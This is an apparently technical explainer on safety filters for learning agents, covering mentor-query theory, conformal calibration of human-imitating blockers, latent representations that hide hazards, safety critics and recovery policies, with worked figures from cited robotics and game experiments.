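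The guarantee is an average over all the training sets the user might have collected, so any particular classifier can do worse. It also holds only if future failures resemble past ones. When all the training flights started on one side of the room, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started on the other side. The miss rate stayed close to the 5 per cent target when a quarter of the training flights started there too.

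A learning agent breaks this requirement by changing its behaviour. Feldman and colleagues saw a version of the problem when they altered the drone's planner to steer around the flagged region at all times. The drone still crashed in 32 per cent of runs, mostly at the corners of obstacles. Crashes fell to 14 per cent when the drone kept its original behaviour until an alarm and then steered towards a path that had been safe before.

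### What asking for help can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied mathematically how often an agent has to ask for help in order to stay safe. At each of T steps, the agent observes a state and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The number μ_t is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

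μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks compound over many steps. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus the agent's chance. Ideally, as T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help would approach zero. The agent would then be about as safe as the mentor while needing less and less supervision.

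The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to states it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a similar state:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action a in state x, π(x) is the mentor's action in x, and L is a constant. If the mentor brakes for a pedestrian 10 metres away, braking should also be nearly the best choice at 10.5 metres.

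Even with this assumption, any algorithm whose share of questions approaches zero has regret approaching 1 in some environments. In these environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible states into many small sections and choose at random which of two actions is safe in each, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the safe action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent has asked for help in 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With L = 1, each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

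In any scheme where a person labels for a few hours and then leaves for good, nothing ensures that the labels cover the hazards the agent will meet later. Such a scheme can still work well. The Pong blocker did, but only because the danger in Pong follows a simple pattern.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. One example is the class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance". A few answers from the mentor narrow down the distance enough to settle what to do in most other states. The random sections have no such pattern, so each new section needs its own answer. For rules like the braking one, the proof also requires that states do not concentrate too heavily in any small region, because an environment that always presented the hardest case could keep the agent unsure what to do.

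Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero. It asks for help in two situations:

- It asks at random, with a small probability at each step, and gives more weight to the policies in the class that agree with the mentor's answers. This keeps the number of mistakes low.
- It asks whenever the current state is too far from every earlier state in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is about to take. This keeps the risk from any single mistake low.

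Both kinds of question are necessary. Without the distance check, the agent could make a rare but very dangerous mistake in an unfamiliar state.

### Irreversible environments and the limits of the theorems

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of states, and only avoiding catastrophes counts. In reality, one bad action can lead to different, worse states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where some actions cannot be undone and the agent is never reset and must also earn reward.

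An agent may face a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it has tried neither, it cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt. A mentor can show it the right action.

The 2025 paper defines regret as the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when both start from the same state. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would, and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophes in the sense of the 2024 model keeps both losses small. As the number of steps grows, the average loss of reward per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help both approach zero.

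The rate may fall extremely slowly, however. Leaving constants aside, the bound on it shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension, halving the rate takes 16 times as many steps. With ten dimensions, it takes about four million times as many. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent in an orderly environment might need far less help. For the careful Pong agent, though, the share of observations that a person looks at would have to fall to about 1 in 600, and the theorem does not promise that within any practical number of steps.

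The guarantees also depend on several assumptions about the mentor and the agent:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy and answers before the agent has to act.
- The agent knows in advance which class the mentor's policy belongs to.
- The agent sees the complete state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations.

Human overseers do not fully meet the first condition, because they make mistakes and their standards can change. The agent's safety is also measured against the mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy the theorem and still cause catastrophes.

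Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, so that it does not have to ask for help in every region of the environment. The labels a person has already produced for a blocker might serve as this data, if they record the safe action the person chose as well as the action the person blocked.

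## Training the classifier and setting its threshold

The classifier learns from a person's labels to give dangerous actions higher scores than safe ones. Someone then picks a threshold, the score at which blocking starts. A low enough threshold can reduce the number of missed hazards to almost any level, but how many safe actions it also blocks depends on how well the classifier can tell them from dangerous ones.

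### Learning from the labels

The classifier outputs a danger score p between 0 and 1. In the Atari blocker of Saunders and colleagues, convolutional layers process the game frame, the program appends the proposed action to their output, and two more layers compute p from the combination. The Pong network was small, with two convolutional layers of four filters each and two layers of ten units.

Training compares the score with the label y, which is 1 if the person blocked the action and 0 otherwise. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

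−[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

A hazard scored 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, one scored 0.1 adds 2.3, and one scored 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count most. The program averages the loss over a batch of examples (400 in the Atari experiments), adjusts the network slightly to reduce the average, and repeats with the next batch.

Suppose ten examples look identical to the network and one is a hazard. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each example a score of p = 0.1. A well-trained network's score is therefore roughly the share of hazards among examples that look alike to it.

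A network can also achieve a low loss by memorising its examples, so researchers keep some back for testing. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied blockers for a simulated ball in a maze. They split 3,000 episodes into 1,600 for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for setting the threshold and 400 for the final test. Each episode has to stay within one group, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and splitting frames at random would put near-copies of the training examples into the test.

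Accuracy on held-out examples can still be misleading. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell from camera images whether a pan of wax had overheated. Its overall accuracy was 87 per cent, but the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on overheated images was only 63 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. With infrared images, both figures were above 96 per cent.

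### Giving rare hazards more weight

Giving hazards the same total weight as safe examples, as Saunders and colleagues did in two of their games, changes the meaning of the score. If q is the real share of hazards among similar examples and each hazard counts w times as much as a safe example, the loss is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

With one hazard in 166 observations, as in Pong, weighting the two classes equally means w = 165. An action with a 1 in 166 chance of being a hazard then gets a score of 0.5. For a network flexible enough to fit any pattern, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold, because the ranking of actions stays the same. For a small network that can't fit every pattern, weighting can also change the ranking.

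In large networks, the effect of weighting may disappear. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that deep image classifiers trained with very different weights ended up with similar solutions after enough training. Once a network fits every example, each loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 165 changes little. Leaving out part of the training set had a lasting effect, however. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller project, also found that weighting made no difference to deep networks trained on unbalanced image classes. Neither study tested blockers, and the Atari networks were small enough that weighting may have mattered there.

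### Choosing between misses and false blocks

If scores behave like probabilities, the threshold follows from the harm that each error does. Let M be the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false block. Blocking is worthwhile when p × M is at least (1 − p) × F, which gives a threshold of

F / (F + M)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the blocker should stop any action with a score of about 0.001 or more. A threshold of 0.5 would let through an action with a 40 per cent chance of being hazardous.

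A catastrophe, however, is an outcome the overseer will not accept even once, so no finite M describes it. Taken literally, an infinite M sets the threshold at 0, and the blocker stops every action. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, similarly note that a warning system for drivers or robots never misses a danger if it always warns, but then nobody can use it. To get a working agent, the overseer has to tolerate some chance of a miss.

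Saunders and colleagues chose their threshold by trial, starting very low, so that the blocker stopped many safe actions, and gradually raising it until the agent could learn the task. Starting low makes sense because a threshold that is too low wastes training time, while one that is too high lets a catastrophe through. This method was good enough for Pong and Space Invaders. However, the agent's progress shows only that false blocks have become tolerable, and can't be used to estimate how many hazards will get through.

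Another common approach is to try many thresholds on labelled data and pick one that misses few hazards. Luo and colleagues point out that this guarantees nothing about new cases. For example, a blocker that misses 5 per cent of hazards still has about a one in five chance of catching all 30 hazards in a test.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, the method behind the drone alarm of Feldman and colleagues, can set a threshold that keeps the chance of missing a new hazard at or below a chosen limit δ. Mootz and colleagues used it with δ = 0.02:

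1. They finished training the classifier and made no further changes to it.
2. They took one hazard from each of the 600 calibration episodes, choosing only hazards that braking could still have averted. Two episodes had none, which left 598.
3. The classifier scored each of the 598 hazards.
4. They sorted the scores from lowest to highest and calculated k = δ × (598 + 1) = 11.98, rounded down to 11.
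5. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The blocker stops any action that scores at least that much.

Ten of the 598 hazards score below the threshold. By the same ranking argument as for the drone alarm, a new hazard from the same source gets through only if its score is among the lowest 11 of the 599. The chance of a miss is therefore 11/599, or 1.84 per cent.

The limit on misses holds however good or bad the classifier is. A poor classifier produces more false blocks, though, because it gives many safe actions scores as high as those of real hazards.

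As with the drone alarm, a stricter limit requires more hazards. The minimum is 1/δ − 1, which is 49 for a limit of 2 per cent and 499 for 0.2 per cent. At δ = 0.002, the 598 hazards in the maze are just enough, and the threshold is the lowest score among them. The 120 hazards from Pong could support a limit of 0.83 per cent at best, and only if Saunders and colleagues had used none of them for training.

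Luo and colleagues prove that too few hazards make false blocks unavoidable. They consider systems that decide only by ranking a new score against T stored hazards. If such a system has to keep its miss rate at or below ε whatever the data look like, it must stop at least

1 − (T + 1) × ε

of all safe cases. The most cautious ranking rule that ever lets anything through has a miss rate of 1/(T + 1). To go lower, the system has to stop additional cases at random. With 30 hazards and a limit of 1 per cent, it would stop at least 69 per cent of safe actions.

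The limit δ can be chosen from the acceptable risk for a whole run. Feldman and colleagues show that if ε is the limit on the miss rate and a robot fails in a share β of its runs, it fails without a warning in at most ε × β of all runs. Their simulated drone crashed in 52 per cent of runs, so keeping crashes without a warning below 1 per cent of runs would mean setting ε to 0.01/0.52, or about 1.9 per cent, which requires at least 51 recorded crashes.

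### How far the guarantee reaches

New hazards must still resemble the calibration hazards, and they may not, because the agent's behavior changes as it learns. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every order of the 599 hazards is equally likely. Taking only one hazard per episode helps, because hazards from the same episode tend to be alike.

Even when the condition holds, the limit applies only on average. According to *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), if the threshold is the K-th of N sorted scores, the share of new scores below it varies, following a Beta distribution with parameters K and N + 1 − K.

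For the 11th of 598 scores, this gives an average miss rate of 1.84 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. A particular threshold has about a 35 per cent chance of missing more than 2 per cent of hazards, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of missing more than 4 per cent. With 50 calibration hazards, the chance of missing more than 4 per cent would be 13 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes. In a test on synthetic data, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found that with 100 examples the guaranteed average was no longer a useful guide to the rate a user would get.

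Luo and colleagues point out that misses can also come in clusters, because the guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately and allows failures to be correlated. A driver who has one near-collision in a lifetime can rely on the guarantee, but a company with a large fleet might see many warnings fail at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation in two sets of real driving data. A blocker that guards one agent for millions of steps faces a risk more like the fleet's, because the agent may propose the same missed action repeatedly.

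A conventional statistical guarantee, which treats failures as independent, would rule out such clusters. It also needs many more hazards. For a miss rate of ε, the number it needs is proportional to 1/ε², while the conformal method needs about 1/ε. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, the conventional bound that Luo and colleagues use requires about 600 hazards for 95 per cent confidence. They found that about 30 were enough for conformal calibration to work well.

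The threshold can also change during use. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) compare the predicted safety of each action with a value calculated after the next observation. When predictions turn out too optimistic, their program raises the predicted safety required to accept an action, and after enough errors it switches to a backup policy. When the errors are small, it lowers the requirement again. This bounds the long-run average of errors, so it suits changing conditions better than a fixed threshold, but it gives less protection against a single early catastrophe.

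### The same miss rate at different costs

Two blockers with the same limit on misses can differ greatly in how many safe actions they stop. Kim and colleagues showed this with a real robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. They set thresholds from 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12 per cent. A camera-only system and one that also had a touch sensor both let the robot spill the rice in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty, so that pouring was harmless, the system with the touch sensor allowed it 60 per cent of the time and the camera-only system 18 per cent. The camera images did not show whether the bottle was full, so the camera-only system needed a threshold low enough to stop most pours.

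In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the camera captured the block that the ball had to avoid, but the software discarded that information. A planner steered the ball through a U-shaped maze with one block at a random position. The program received the ball's position and speed directly, while the block appeared only in the images. A neural network called an encoder compressed these inputs into a shorter list of numbers, the representation, which the blocker's classifier took as input along with the proposed action. Each action consisted of five pushes and counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

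The researchers compared three representations:

- **The planner's own.** The encoder learned to predict what would happen next, without any safety labels.
- **A jointly trained one.** The encoder learned the same prediction task and also learned to predict the safety labels.
- **A separate one.** A second encoder learned from safety labels alone, and the planner kept its original encoder.

They trained the same type of small classifier on each and calibrated it on 598 hazards. For comparison, they did the same with only the ball's position and velocity, and again with the full simulator state, which includes the block's position. The table shows the share of safe actions that each classifier blocked.

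| What the classifier reads | δ = 0.002 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's representation | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained representation | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety representation | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Position and velocity only | 84.0% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 36.5% | 8.2% |
| Full simulator state | 60.0% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 16.3% | 5.0% |

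With the limit on misses set at δ = 0.02, the separate representation roughly halved the number of false blocks. Its advantage grew at stricter limits and disappeared at the looser limit of δ = 0.2. Adding safety labels to the planner's training made little difference.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. The full simulator state contains everything relevant, yet the classifier that used it blocked more safe actions than the one with the separate representation. A representation also has to present the information in a form that a small classifier can use. Mootz and colleagues therefore say that their numbers apply to the classifiers they trained, not to the best possible classifier for each representation.

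False blocks also kept the ball from its goal. With no blocker, the planner reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With the blocker that used the separate representation, the planner still reached 72 per cent, and collisions fell to 7 per cent. The blockers that used the planner's representation and the jointly trained one reduced collisions further, to about 4 and 1 per cent respectively, but the planner reached only 39 and 32 per cent of reachable goals. In most episodes with these two blockers, the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

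The study covers one maze and one world model (the learned model that the planner uses to predict what will happen). The calibration data came from random actions rather than the purposeful ones a planner proposes, so the 2 per cent limit does not strictly apply to the runs with the planner. Mootz and colleagues list extending the limit to those actions among their next steps.

### Why some false blocks are unavoidable

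If two situations have the same representation and the agent proposes the same action in both, any classifier that uses only the representation and the action gives them the same score. If one situation is safe and the other is hazardous, the classifier has to block the action in both to avoid missing the hazard.

A network represents almost every image with slightly different numbers, so two recorded situations rarely match exactly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar ones, sorting the representations into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins, which makes 900 cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard.

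They then prove that any blocker that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard in the data must stop at least the overlap share of safe examples. One such blocker stops exactly that share.

For the proof, let cell j contain a_j safe examples and b_j hazards. A blocker that misses no hazard must stop every cell where b_j is at least 1, including all a_j safe examples there. The number of safe examples stopped is therefore at least the sum of a_j over those cells, and dividing that sum by the total number of safe examples gives the overlap. A blocker that stops exactly those cells misses no hazard and reaches this minimum.

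A small made-up dataset shows how this works:

| Cell | Safe examples | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is 50 out of 100. A blocker that must catch every hazard has to block both cells, which causes 50 false blocks, 30 of them because of the single hazard in cell B. A blocker that may miss one hazard in ten can allow cell B, so it wrongly blocks only the 20 safe examples in cell C.

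In the maze, the overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for the planner's representation, 94 to 96 per cent for the jointly trained one and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate one. These figures depend on cell size. With 200 clusters instead of 100, they fell to 84–86, 78–81 and 37 per cent. The overlap would be zero if every example had its own cell and 100 per cent if they all shared one. It is therefore useful for comparing representations at the same cell size, but it does not predict how many safe actions a trained blocker will stop. The trained blockers stopped a far smaller percentage, because a classifier can distinguish examples within a cell and the calibration allowed them to miss 2 per cent of hazards.

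### A good average that hides a weakness

The blocker with the planner's representation missed 1.8 per cent of all hazards, within its limit of 2 per cent, but it missed 15.3 per cent of the hazards that existed only because of the block. The blocker with the separate representation missed 2.1 per cent of all hazards and 2.9 per cent of those that existed only because of the block.

The overall miss rate can look low because the walls cause most of the hazards. Suppose the block causes 100 out of 1,000 hazards and the walls cause the other 900. A blocker that misses 15 of the block hazards and 3 of the wall hazards has an overall miss rate of 1.8 per cent, even though it misses 15 per cent of the block hazards.

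Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes to check whether each representation encoded the block's position. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. With the planner's representation, the blocker stopped the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The blocker was correct on both scenes in 10 per cent of pairs with the jointly trained representation and in 86 per cent with the separate one.

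Calibrating on each kind of hazard separately would expose this weakness. Luo and colleagues use a form of conformal prediction with a separate guarantee for each category of data. In the maze, a researcher could calculate one threshold from wall hazards and another from block hazards, then use the lower of the two. The limit of 2 per cent would then hold for both kinds, as long as there were at least 49 examples of each. But the researcher would have to think of the categories in advance. With the planner's representation, the blocker would also stop many more safe actions, because it still could not tell where the block was.

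No threshold can restore information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, demonstrate this with a system described by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In a simple version, the system is safe as long as

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

is not negative. The encoder keeps only x₁, which stays at 0, while x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly 0. If x₂ starts at 0, h is always 1. If it starts at 0.01 and grows as 0.01 × eᵗ, h becomes negative after about 4.6 units of time. The representation is identical in both runs at every moment, so no program that reads only the representation and the control signals can tell them apart. A model that predicts the representation makes no errors either, so checking its predictions reveals nothing. The problem is less severe if the hidden quantity shrinks over time or can do only limited harm, since a large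 enough safety margin can then cover it.

A human overseer watching the maze would see the block, but people have the same limit when the danger is invisible to them. For example, they cannot tell by looking whether an opaque bottle contains rice.

### False blocks when hazards are rare

In the maze data, 16.8 per cent of actions were hazards. Out of 1,000 proposed actions, 168 would be hazards and 832 would be safe. The error rates at δ = 0.02 then give these approximate counts:

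| Representation | Hazards stopped | Hazards missed | Safe actions stopped | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 165 | 3 | 251 | 581 |
| Jointly trained | 164 | 4 | 265 | 567 |
| Separate | 164 | 4 | 134 | 698 |

About 40 per cent of blocks (165 of 416) are correct with the planner's representation, compared with 55 per cent (164 of 298) with the separate one. Tightening δ to 0.002 would prevent about three more misses in either case, but it would add about 305 false blocks with the planner's representation and 99 with the separate one.

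Random actions cause many accidents, so hazards are unusually common in these data. In general, if π is the share of hazards among proposed actions, r the share of hazards that the blocker stops and f the share of safe actions that it stops, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

Suppose only one action in 100,000 is a hazard and the error rates stay the same. For every 100,000 actions, the blocker with the separate representation would stop about 16,100 safe ones and, almost always, the one hazard. The blocker with the planner's representation would stop about 30,200 safe ones. Even a blocker that stopped 1 per cent of safe actions would make about 1,000 false blocks for every correct one. For half of its blocks to be correct, a blocker could stop no more than about one safe action in 100,000.

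Misses would still add up over a long run. At a miss rate of 2 per cent, the classifier would let through 20 of the 1,000 hazards in 100 million actions.

However, the error rates might change. The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues proposed hazards about this rarely once trained, and it still mastered the game with its blocker in place. A skilled agent may spend most of its time far from danger, where even a modest classifier can recognise safe actions. The share of safe actions that a blocker stops therefore depends on how often the agent comes close to a hazard, and a figure measured on random actions may be too high for a careful agent.

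A person could review the blocked actions and release the safe ones. At the pace of the Pong overseers, checking the 16,100 blocks for each real hazard would take about 3.6 hours, compared with 22 hours to watch every action. However, the reviewer would never see the hazards that the blocker let through.

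## Dangers that must be recognised several steps ahead

A blocker trained on the moment before harm can prevent only harm that a different last action would avoid. For example, if an agent in a platform game jumps at a lava pit that is too wide to clear, and the controls have no effect in mid-air, blocking its last action before it hits the lava won't save it.

| State | Action | Next state | Could another action prevent the fall? |
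|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge | Jump | Rising | Yes |
| Rising | Any | Falling | No |
| Falling | Any | In the lava | No |

If an agent can fall into lava and the labels mark the last action before the harm, the classifier learns to block whatever the agent does while falling. It may do this without error, and would then show no misses when tested on held-out labels of the same kind. But the agent still lands in the lava every time it falls, because the fallback action that replaces a blocked one has no effect in mid-air either.

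The dangerous action is the jump at the edge, two steps earlier. Moving every label back two steps would work for this pit, but a longer jump would need an earlier label, and a label placed too early would mark harmless running as dangerous. A person who knows the game could mark each take-off in the recordings, but researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid that work.

### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the chance that the agent will fail at any later point if it takes a given action now. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the equation

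Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is itself a failure, such as being in the lava, and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. Only the failure itself needs a label, because the equation carries the signal back to earlier actions.

With γ = 0.9, the scores for the jump are:

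1. In the lava, I(s) is 1, so the score is 1.
2. While the agent is falling, any action scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
3. While it is rising, any action scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
4. At the edge, jumping scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore blocks the jump while the agent is still on firm ground. The critic doesn't learn this at once, because if all scores start at 0, each round of updates may move the signal back by only one step. If half of all such jumps cleared the pit, the score at the edge would settle at about 0.36.

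The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the critic can detect a failure. With γ = 0.9, an inevitable failure k steps away scores 0.9 to the power k, so a threshold of 0.2 flags it up to 15 steps ahead. With γ = 0.5, the same threshold flags it at most two steps ahead. With γ = 1, the score is the probability of ever failing.

The score also depends on what the agent does next. Running towards the edge is harmless if the agent then stops, but a critic trained on a beginner's runs may score it as dangerous because the beginner usually went on to jump. To reduce this overestimation of danger, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on runs in which it already filters the agent's actions.

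In one test, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them, while random noise disturbed its movements. It went around with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk of failure below the threshold, under four assumptions:

- The critic's scores are exact.
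- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The training data cover every state and action the agent meets later.
- Every state that is not a failure offers an action that can lead to another such state.

The lava jump violates the last assumption, because a falling agent has not failed yet but no action can keep it out of the lava. The proof would cover the jump only if someone also labelled the mid-air states as failures, and the critic was meant to spare people that work.

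### Why conservative critics still allow failures

A critic may give an action a low score simply because the agent has never tried it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, push such scores up on purpose by adding a term to the training loss:

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of actions the current policy would choose)

Reducing the loss during training raises the scores of actions that the policy favours but that are missing from the data. The number α controls the strength of this effect. At each step, the program draws 100 candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above the threshold.

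Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of failure after each update of the policy. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2d) × γ × c / (1 − γ)²

where

- χ is the failure rate that the user is willing to accept,
- ζ is the error in measuring the previous policy's failure rate, which shrinks with more data,
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the danger,
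- d limits how far one update can change the policy, and
- c is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from switching to the new policy's actions.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the last term is 1.4, which is larger than any probability can be. To cancel that term, the critic would have to overestimate the danger by 0.014 on average, and overestimates cause false blocks.

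In five simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method cut failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. But agents still failed quite often early in training when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ to 0. They attribute this mainly to the critic's neural network, which is inaccurate at first. The theorem also limits only the probability of failure, so failures can still happen.

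A more basic obstacle is that the critic learns what failure is only when the agent fails. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent that starts without data has to fail a few times. They prove that, if χ shrinks at the right rate during training, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps lead to at most about twice as many failures. This limit is good progress for a robot that can get up after a fall, but not where a failure would be catastrophic.

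### A second policy that steers back to safety

Failures can also be recorded before the agent starts learning. For *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues steered simulated agents towards the nearest obstacle and trained a safety critic on the collisions. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, they recorded 20,000 transitions, though 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without this early training, but it dropped much less when the critic was frozen once the agent started learning.

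A single fallback action, such as braking, may not be enough when escaping danger takes several moves. Recovery RL therefore uses two policies. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's score. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over until the task policy proposes a safe enough action.

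Thananjeyan and colleagues measured success by the ratio

(completed tasks + 1) / (violations + 1)

On six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than for the next best method, and on a real surgical robot it was 3 times higher. The ratio measures efficiency and can hide many violations. With one added to each count, an agent with 10 successes and 1 violation scores 5.5, and so does one with 1,000 successes and 181 violations.

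In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the recovery policy could not handle. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same alarm could also be used to call a human supervisor. That would help if the recovery policy only lacked the skill to avoid the violation. If the alarm came too late, as when an agent is already falling towards the lava, a person could do no more than the recovery policy.

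### Checking imagined futures

A blocker that recognises only immediate harm can still look ahead if another program predicts what will happen. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, combine the two:

1. Several learned models predict the state that would follow the agent's next action.
2. The agent's policy chooses an action in each predicted state, and the models predict again, for a fixed number of steps.
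3. Four blockers, trained to imitate human decisions, score every imagined step, and the program averages their scores.
4. If the highest average reaches the threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and executes the first one.

For the lava jump, the models would predict the agent rising, falling and landing. The blockers only need to recognise the landing, so labels on the last step before harm are enough.

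Xu and colleagues marked only contact with an obstacle as unsafe, so each judgement took about 0.1 seconds. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. To see more hazards in that time, they started some episodes close to the obstacle and hid the collision penalty from the agent so that it did not quickly learn to stay away.

Two versions of one task show how far ahead the models have to predict. A puck moves towards a target and must not enter a forbidden area. Its top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version it can lose all of that speed in a single step, and in the other it can lose only 0.002 per step. The slow-braking puck therefore needs about 13 steps and 0.15 units to stop from top speed. A one-step check covers only 0.025 units. The ten-step check that Xu and colleagues used covers 0.25 units, so the program can detect the danger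 while the puck still has room to stop.

They compared their method with a version of the one-step blocker of Saunders and colleagues, adapted to continuous movements. The one-step blocker prevented catastrophes with the fast-braking puck but not in the other four tasks. The look-ahead method came close to zero catastrophes with both pucks and also did well with the robots. The two methods also differed in how they penalised danger and encouraged exploration, so the comparison does not entirely isolate the effect of looking ahead. But both used the same blockers and planner, and the one-step version failed in the tasks where one would expect it to, given the braking distances.

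Someone still has to understand the task well enough to choose how many steps to look ahead. Xu and colleagues found that looking further than necessary made little difference to safety but required extra computation. Their method has no formal guarantee, and a prediction error early in an imagined run affects every later step. For example, a model that slightly overestimates the length of a jump could wrongly predict that the agent will land safely on the far side.

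### Labels for whole runs

When a run ends in the lava, anyone can label the run as a failure, but it is harder to say which of its actions were to blame. It is also hard to call any action safe, since it might lead to a failure on another occasion. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid both judgements. They train a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs that come from failed runs from pairs drawn from all runs. The risk of a pair then follows from Bayes' theorem:

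risk(s, a) = (frequency of the pair in failed runs × share of runs that fail) / frequency of the pair in all runs

Suppose 20 per cent of runs end in the lava. Jumping at the edge makes up 5 per cent of the pairs in failed runs and 1 per cent of the pairs in all runs, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 1. Running along the platform makes up 10 per cent of the pairs in both, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.2. Its risk is low, even though it happens in every failed run, because it happens in every other run too. Like a safety critic's score, the risk depends on the agent's policy, so it changes as the agent learns.

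When the predicted risk exceeds 0.9, the program ends the run. It also reduces the reward at every step in proportion to the predicted risk. It doesn't substitute another action, so it suits a simulator, where a run can end at any moment, better than a real robot in mid-stride.

Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises in a straight line from the start of a failed run to its end. If a run would last 100 steps and starts with a risk of 0.1, the program stops it after 88 steps. The lava jump doesn't fit this assumption, because its risk goes from low to certain in one step.

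The published algorithm also differs from the theory. The theory counts every pair in a failed run as a positive example, but the algorithm stores only the pair at which the violation occurs. A classifier trained by the algorithm therefore has the same weakness as the one that blocked the falling agent, unless earlier states happen to resemble the last one.

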